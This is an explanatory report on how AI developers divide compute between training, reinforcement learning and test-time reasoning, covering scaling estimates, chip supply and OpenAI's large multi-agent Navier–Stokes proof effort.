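A smaller model costs less to train and less to run, which leaves compute for more attempts. Snell and colleagues calculated how much. Let X be the compute for training a model and Y the compute for all its ordinary use afterwards. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, costs M(X + Y). For the same total, the small model can use f times its ordinary test-time compute, where X + fY = M(X + Y), or

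f = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

They compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger. Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as running the model, so X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to tokens generated in use. The table applies the formula to their three cases.

| Tokens generated in use for each training token | Test-time compute the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258x |
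| 0.79 | 63x |
| 22 | 16x |

With light use, the small model had enough compute for hundreds of attempts per question, and it generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions. With heavy use, or on hard questions, training the larger model was usually a better use of compute. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the large one gave only one answer per question and might have done better if some of its extra training compute had gone into more data.

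The best model size for a given amount of compute also depends on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with the 70-billion-parameter version, using equal compute to run each. The smaller model solved more problems in at least one attempt on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger one almost always did better on programming contests.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers a theoretical rule for dividing computing between training and repeated attempts at a question. In its mathematical model, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−β). Halving the failures takes four times as many attempts when β = 0.5, but only twice as many when β = 1. Training increases β, making each later attempt more valuable, until β reaches a limit set by how many questions are inherently difficult. The rule is therefore to use computing for training until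 β stops rising, and for attempts after that. This is a guide at best, because the mathematical model is far simpler than a language model and assumes a perfect checker.

Developers can also plan for repeated attempts before they train a model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with a term for the number of attempts k:

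L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The other letters are constants, and this β is unrelated to Levi's. Training compute limits 6ND, and the compute available for each question limits 2Nk. Halving the number of parameters, N, therefore allows twice as many training tokens, D, and twice as many attempts, k.

They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under the formula, the best models were much smaller, and trained on far more text, than those that follow the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In one comparison with equal budgets, a 455-million-parameter model trained on about 9 billion tokens had two attempts to predict the last word of a passage and succeeded 27% of the time. A 37-million-parameter model trained on about 115 billion tokens had 27 attempts and succeeded 50% of the time. Small models with long training did better on all eight tasks, and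 the advantage remained after further training on three of them.

Roberts and colleagues count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so their result applies fully only where a reliable checker exists. All the models they tested were tiny, and on some tasks even the best ones succeeded less than 2% of the time. The direction of the result is plausible for larger models, since developers already train small models for longer than is optimal under the Chinchilla rule. But nobody has shown that the best size shrinks as much at the frontier, where a model that is too small may have no realistic chance of solving the hardest problems.

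## How much can a model learn from its own reasoning?

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts use compute every time someone asks a question. A developer can make part of the benefit permanent by training the model on its own attempts, so that it later succeeds more often. Developers make reasoning models this way. The training requires little new human text, but it requires compute and a supply of problems whose answers a computer can check.

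### From checked attempts to a better model

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program checks the answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the updated model moves on to the next batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) typically used 48 mathematics problems per batch, with 16 attempts at each.

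In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward, and the difference determines how strongly it pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. Here is a toy batch of three problems with eight attempts each.

| Problem | Correct attempts | Average reward | Push for each correct attempt | Push for each wrong attempt |
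|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Medium | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Only the medium problem changes the model. Every token in the two correct solutions to that problem becomes more likely, including any pointless steps, because the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the steps that helped. Over many problems, useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so these errors in credit tend to average out.

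Problems stop being useful for training as the model gets better at them, so Khatri and colleagues drop any problem that the model has solved in at least 90% of its attempts. At the other extreme, a model with a 1% success rate on a problem has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. At a 0.01% success rate, the chance is about 1 in 600. Training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve sometimes, and harder ones may come within reach later.

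Generating the model's attempts at problems takes a large share of the compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats the total number of attempts as the budget, which a developer can use for more problems, more attempts at each problem or more rounds of updates.

### AlphaGo Zero and the search loop

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the attempts as a search and the updates as the step that uses the results to change the model's parameters. The best-known success of this loop of search and updates is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Its neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations, which led to a better choice than the network made without search.

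DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game. A better network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. The program started with random moves and no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The network learned only part of what the search could do. After a longer training run, the full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Without search, the same network had a rating of 3,055, about as strong as the first AlphaGo with search. With that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

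A similar loop is possible with language models. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems when it answers immediately and 60% when it reasons at length. If training on the reasoned answers raised its immediate accuracy to 45%, long reasoning might then reach 70%, and the next round would train on those better answers. The loop stalls when reasoning at length no longer improves on the model's immediate answers.

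Reinforcement learning has mostly taught language models to reason better in writing. Epoch AI notes that models are quickly getting better at solving problems without written steps, but reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. However, reinforcement learning can shorten written reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty for long thinking. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its reasoning again to solve more problems.

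Go also has advantages that most other tasks lack. Its rules are enough to simulate the game perfectly and determine the winner, and in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. A language model needs someone to supply suitable problems, and many fields have no reliable way to check its answers. The model also has far more choices at each step than a Go player does. Shen, Li and colleagues point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) that an untrained language model would almost never earn a reward, so developers have to start from a pretrained one.

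Even in games, the returns to training are not always regular. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and rated them by comparing their scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 Elo points in one game and 241 in the other, enough for the better-trained agent to outscore the other about 80% of the time. But in one game, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. Zheng and colleagues argue that we should not expect a scaling law in every environment.

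### Ord's estimate of what more training buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to improve language models. He compared two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. The results for o1's successor, o3, are roughly consistent with this estimate, as its accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

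By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason three times as long. That fits a comparison of o1 and o3. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, which earlier studies suggest is equivalent to 1,000 times more test-time compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute for the same gain, so matching one of those jumps would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

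Early increases in reinforcement learning still added little to total training compute because they started from almost nothing. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If a developer increases reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by 9%. But a chart from xAI suggests that reinforcement learning and pretraining used about equal compute for Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that a millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production.

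Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by enabling the model to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord attributes most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor to reasoning about 30 times as long, whereas Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training. On either estimate, much of the improvement requires more test-time compute for every query.

This matters a great deal if the number of chips is fixed. Suppose a company already splits its training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It could double the compute for reinforcement learning by giving up pretraining, but by Ord's rule that would help only as much as letting the model reason 1.4 times as long.

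### What the replies change

Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but doubts Ord's 10,000-fold figure because it is based on a few points read from company graphs. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Performance rose more than twice as steeply with the method Khatri and colleagues recommend as with an older one, though at a much smaller scale. If developers could double the slope for frontier models, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

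Reinforcement learning and test-time compute are also not fully interchangeable. A commenter on Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* (2025) pointed out that even unlimited reasoning would not bring GPT-4 up to GPT-5's level. More training seems to raise the level at which further reasoning stops helping. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning productive, but replied that someone still has to pay for that reasoning each time.

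Participants in the discussion also suggested that longer attempts partly explain the shallow slope. During DeepSeek-R1's training, its attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, n, total compute grows as n². A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope on a logarithmic graph. Limiting the length of attempts might avoid this.

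The commenter who raised the effect of length guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, well below Ord's figure of a million. Even at that rate, scaling up reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to improve a model, so on fixed chips the main hope is better algorithms and training problems.

### Training curves and their ceilings

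Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance rises during reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, training achieves 80% of that gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run accurately predicted the second half.

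The ceiling depends on how the model is trained. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed a smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so these ceilings do not measure how well the skills would transfer to other tasks.

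It is hard to tell early in training whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and one that rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The two fits were often almost identical. When they continued training to 350 steps, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the constant-gain curve, while one that also included programming levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

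The returns from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. In the researchers' projections, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. They found a similar link to pretraining in a language model trained on mathematical text. If this holds for frontier models, a halt in the growth of pretraining would also limit what reinforcement learning can add.

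### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning from a teacher model.

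Training can raise a model's average success rate while making it less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training the rates are 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate has risen from about 10% to 45%. But with 1,000 attempts at B, the base model is almost certain to solve it at least once, while the trained model has only a 63% chance.

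In other experiments, training improved results even when models were allowed many attempts. Khatri and colleagues describe *ProRL*, a 2025 study in which unusually long training led a small model to solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised one model's success on BoxNet, a task it had rarely solved before, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. But their most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported.

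Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' strategies. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy missing from all 16 of the base model's attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all the base model's attempts compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used a faster search. But 16 attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can increase or reduce the number of problems solved.

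In chess, Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability the model gave every legal move before and after training. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why training greatly improved the success rate with one attempt but often barely improved it with 16. Meta reports that both rates rose steadily for Muse Spark, though only on the training problems.

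The evidence suggests that this training mainly shifts probability among things the model could already write. This is a weaker limit than it sounds, because AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played any winning sequence by chance. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the model needs 100,000 times fewer attempts, which on a fixed stock of chips is practically a new ability. AI systems have also proved results that no human text contained, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, which Genewein and colleagues mention. These proofs show that AI systems aren't limited to known human solutions, though they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

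### Replacing human text

Pretraining may soon run short of human text. A commenter on Ord's essay estimated that this would happen with training runs of about 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, or 2 to 20 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. By the Chinchilla rule, such runs would need about 60 to 180 trillion tokens.

The shortage of text would be less urgent if training runs stopped growing, because a run of fixed size needs a fixed amount. Developers could still run short if they trained smaller models for longer.

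Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from a model's own interactions, in simulations or the real world, may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly. This data comes from training environments, which combine a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a way to check the result. A programming environment might contain a project with a known bug, tools to edit and run the code, and tests that pass once the bug is fixed.

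OpenAI's models suggest how much post-training can achieve without a new base model. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of gains came from post-training. But OpenAI also greatly increased the compute for reinforcement learning in that period, so the gains do not show what better environments would achieve on their own.

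A model can produce unlimited attempts at a problem, but useful problems are harder to find. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or create enough difficult, varied problems. Khatri and colleagues made several passes through a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. AI models can help build new environments, as they did for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but someone still has to make sure that the tasks are solvable and the checks are sound.

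The model also learns less per unit of compute from self-generated data than from human text. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning an attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce only a single pass or fail. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Longer tasks make this worse. If an attempt takes a million tokens instead of 10,000, the same compute produces about a hundredth as many results.

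### When training on model output does harm

A model's unchecked output contains no new information about the world, and it can leave out some of what the model knew. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages a model writes. A sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of not containing the fact, in which case a new model trained only on that sample could not learn it. If developers train several generations of models this way, each on the previous model's output, rare facts and unusual styles disappear, a process known as model collapse. Keeping the original human text in the training data helps prevent this.

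Checking a model's output adds information, because the checker rules out some of the mistakes. But training on correct answers can still make a model worse at other things. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Qwen model and Google's Gemma on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. On tasks outside mathematics, the small Qwen model improved on some and got worse on others, while Gemma got worse on all of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited the small Qwen model better because it came from the same family as the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts generally caused less forgetting but did not prevent it.

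A faulty checker does more lasting harm in training than at test time, because the model learns to repeat the errors that pass. In the earlier example, 10% of attempts were correct and another 5% were wrong but passed. If training raised both shares in proportion until every attempt passed, the model would have a perfect training score, but a third of its answers would be wrong.

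## How far can longer reasoning and more agents go on a fixed stock of chips?

If the stock of chips is fixed and models don't become more efficient, longer reasoning on one question leaves less computing power for other questions, training or research.

### Dividing a trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a freely available trillion-parameter model, can generate about 400,000 tokens a second if the prompts are fairly short. At that rate, 29 racks produce about a trillion tokens a day.

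Suppose a company has this supply, and its model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of test-time compute, from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase, as Ord estimated for o1. The table assumes that the shortest answers take 1,000 tokens.

| Tokens per question | Questions per day | Accuracy | Correct answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 20% | 200 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 50% | 50 million |
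| 100,000 | 10 million | 80% | 8 million |

The longest reasoning makes each answer most likely to be correct, but the company gets only one twenty-fifth as many correct answers in total. Reasoning at length can still be worthwhile if wrong answers do serious harm, or if short reasoning never solves the questions that matter. And if customers ask only 10 million questions a day, the company gives up no correct answers by reasoning at length, because the chips would otherwise be idle.

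Efficiency gains loosen the constraint. If the compute needed per question fell threefold each year, roughly the rate inferred from hardware-adjusted prices, the company could apply the hundredfold increase to all billion questions after a little over four years.

The table makes long reasoning look more efficient than it is, because it assumes every token takes the same amount of chip time. The chips read the model's parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, once for everyone using a rack at the same moment, but they also have to read a separate KV cache for each user. That cache grows from about 0.28 gigabytes with 8,000 tokens of text to more than 4 gigabytes with 128,000, at which point reading the caches of about 120 users takes as long as reading the whole model.

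Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. This fortyfold drop probably overstates how much long tasks reduce output, because Epoch AI assumes a completely new prompt for every 1,000 tokens of output, whereas an agent can reuse most of its cache from one step to the next. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, put this reuse above 95% in their benchmark of coding agents.

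### How difficulty uses up the budget

Reasoning models use more tokens on harder problems and fail at them more often. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on simple tasks whose size they could control: adding up a list of numbers, checking whether brackets matched, deciding whether a string had an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. The lists had between 2 and 500 items.

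At a given model size, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items, p₀ is the success rate on the smallest problems, and p∞ is the success rate at which the curve levels off, such as 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no question. A larger ν means performance declines more slowly as n grows. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If we take p₀ as 1 and p∞ as 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%.

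We would expect an exponential decline if each extra number carried the same small risk of an error that makes the sum wrong, about 1 in 26 for the smallest model and 1 in 364 for the largest. Even the largest model would get a sum of 500 numbers right only a quarter of the time, so a low error rate per step matters greatly in long work.

Larger models did not reliably use fewer tokens to reach a correct answer. The 70-billion-parameter model used about 47 times as much compute per token as the smallest one, but it could handle sums about 14 times as long. A company with scarce chips should therefore send easy problems to small models and save the large ones for problems that the small ones usually fail.

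These are small models and artificial tasks, and Laber and colleagues did not vary how much reasoning a model could do on the same problem. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) varied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions. But among attempts at the same question with the same budget, the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half.

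So letting a model think longer helps, but attempts that happen to run long are no better than shorter ones, probably often because the model has got stuck. If this pattern holds generally, a company could start several attempts and stop once the quickest few had finished, which would save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Laber and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy rose with the length of reasoning up to a point and then fell.

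### Random errors and consistent ones

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They collected at least 30 answers per question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from inconsistency between attempts. On every task tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench, attempts with more actions than usual were less consistent about which tests they passed.

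Larger models did not reliably make more consistent errors. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up the same or a larger share of the error, though that trend was noisy.

Generating more answers and averaging them reduces random errors. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers at a time, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. Suppose the total error is 0.30, of which 0.18 is variance and 0.12 is bias. Averaging ten attempts reduces the error to 0.138, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.122. The last 90 attempts use nine-tenths of the compute but remove only 0.016, and further attempts can't bring the error below the 0.12 that comes from bias.

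Averaging several attempts also requires a task that the model can restart from the same point. It can restart a proof or a program in a test environment, but an agent that has already sent an email or placed an order usually can't go back and try again.

### What a team adds to repeated attempts

Independent attempts each start from nothing and cannot use what the others found, whereas agents that communicate can keep partial results.

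Checking intermediate results can help much more than making extra attempts. Suppose a proof has ten stages, and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, so one proof takes roughly 10,000 stages of work. If a checker can confirm each stage before the next begins, the model needs two tries per stage on average, or 20 in all, which is about 500 times less work. This example assumes a perfect checker and a known list of stages, and in research, finding the right stages is often the hardest part.

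A single agent could also work through the stages this way. A team is faster when several stages can proceed at once, or when it is unclear which of several routes will work. Agents can also specialise, with one proposing an argument, another looking for mistakes in it and a third writing code to test it. They are usually copies of one model, so this specialisation comes from their instructions, their tools and what each has read. Splitting the work also keeps each agent's text shorter, which reduces the demand on memory.

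Teams of agents waste some of their compute on duplicate work. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 leads at random, they cover only about 63 of them. Copies of the same model are likely to pick the same leads, which makes the overlap worse unless someone assigns the work.

Communication also uses compute, because every agent that reads a message has to process its tokens. If 1,000 agents each send one 200-token message and every agent reads them all, they write 200,000 tokens and read 200 million. Large teams therefore need subgroups, summaries or some other way to limit how much each agent reads.

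Agents that run on the same model share its blind spots, so they may all accept the same false step, and so may a reviewer that runs on that model. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope, because Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of large models are becoming more alike. A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids this problem, but most fields have no equivalent.

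### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-documented use of a very large team of agents is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics. On September 1, they set a new internal model to work on all the problems in the set that were still open, along with several easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups, exchanging messages within each group. The researchers gave some groups versions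 of the Navier–Stokes problem that ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and gave other groups versions that ask for a disproof.

A group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the remaining targets, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once.

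| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | nearly 100 | about 10,000 |
| Hours | about 50 | about 88 |
| Agent-hours, at most | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Output tokens | not published | about 130 billion |
| Messages | not published | 2.7 million |

If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a chatbot, and sent a message about every 20 minutes. At that speed, one agent would have needed a century to produce 130 billion tokens, and a thousand agents would have needed 37 days. On a fixed stock of chips, a bigger team mainly brings the answer sooner. It doesn't reduce the total work unless what the agents learn from one another saves more work than coordination adds.

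Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. Both calculations leave out what the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

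The other 170 billion tokens went to Euler and to the remaining problems. OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem from this effort, so a fair count of the tokens it took should include many that produced no result. People chose to move the agents after the Euler result, which may have been one of the most valuable decisions of the week.

It is hard to tell how much the size of the team contributed, because OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team or with independent attempts, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The agents also built on human work. Quanta Magazine and the mathematicians it interviewed credit Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build singularities from an infinite sequence of layers but had not managed to keep the outside force smooth.

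Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using OpenAI's tools on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

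Even so, the run shows that compute used while running a model can produce results that no one had achieved by other means. The problem was unusually well suited to a large team because it had several distinct versions to divide among groups, an easier related problem to practise on, and an answer that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra needed only 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

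### The supply of tokens and the demand for them

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x a year. Demand seemed to be growing about 10x a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole processed. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows what share of those tokens came from large models.

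There was still plenty of capacity for short requests. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, mostly input, which Epoch AI calculated was equivalent to around 130 million output tokens a second. Long-running agents need more capacity. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips could generate only about 500 million a second when processing very long texts.

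Suppose demand is half of supply today. If demand grows 10x a year and supply grows 3.4x, demand catches up in about eight months. If the stock of chips is frozen and efficiency doesn't improve, demand catches up in less than four months. Some demand is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Twelve more doublings would multiply it by 4,096, so no plausible supply of chips could sustain that pace for long.

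When demand exceeds supply, companies have to raise prices or ration access. Anthropic had already cut quotas at busy hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Epoch AI expects ordinary users to move to smaller models, while programmers and others with valuable work pay more for the largest ones. Smaller models are improving quickly, so ordinary users may not notice much worse service than they have now.

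The supply estimate looked better by November 2026, when Epoch AI put the year's growth at 4.6x for agent capacity and 2.6x for computing capacity. The gap most likely arose because memory speed, which limits agents working with long texts, has improved faster than arithmetic speed in newer chips. In the May analysis, total memory bandwidth was growing 4.1x a year and compute 3.4x. Faster links between chips and better software for sharing chips among users probably helped too.

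With a fixed stock of chips, better software would keep raising output, but faster memory and links arrive only with new chips. If the agent capacity of an average unit of compute rose about 1.8-fold in the year (4.6 divided by 2.6), much of that growth could end when chip purchases stop.

A single company can also grow by outbidding other users for existing chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Even if the world added no chips, the three could expand three- to fivefold by taking over the rest. That would cover a year or two of growth at their recent rates, and they could do it only once.

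### A few very valuable problems or many small ones

If accuracy on a question rises by a constant amount b with each tenfold increase in tokens, and a correct answer has value v, then one more token adds about v × b / (2.3t) in expected value, where t is the number of tokens the question already has. The best way to divide a fixed supply of tokens makes this amount equal for all questions, so t should be proportional to v × b. A question worth a thousand times as much as another should get about a thousand times as many tokens, if both benefit equally from reasoning.

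Most everyday questions are worth little and easy enough that b is small, so they should get short answers from small models. A few problems justify enormous budgets. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have been enough to answer 13 million ordinary questions at 10,000 tokens each. But once a proof is found, everyone can use it, while most everyday answers help one person. The rule breaks down for problems that a model has no realistic chance of solving, where b is zero and any budget is wasted.

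Existing chips could support many runs of this size. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of what the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. A tenth of that capacity could support about 12,000 such runs a year with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, or 1,200 if the model needed ten times as much computing power. It would be harder to find thousands of problems worth millions of dollars each that a model can solve and whose answers someone can check.

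Heavy use by everyone is much further away. Epoch AI estimates that Meta employees use an average of about a million output tokens each per day. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the same Blackwell chips could supply about 520 million people at that rate if the chips did nothing else. Supplying the whole world would take 16 times as much capacity, which efficiency gains of 3x a year would provide in about two and a half years.

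Genewein and colleagues go further and imagine that almost anyone could launch a run like the Navier–Stokes one for a few dollars. If such a run costs $5 million today, its cost would have to fall a millionfold. That would take ten years at the 4x annual improvement they expect from better chips and algorithms together, or about twelve and a half years if chips stopped improving and algorithms continued to improve 3x a year.

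## Could a different kind of AI need far less computing and data?

The methods described so far all improve Transformers that first learn from enormous amounts of text. A human brain learns to reason with far less text and electricity, and probably less computing. Some researchers therefore think a very different design could bring much larger savings than the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency.

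### A thirty-year training run

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. The estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible start from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If imitating each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

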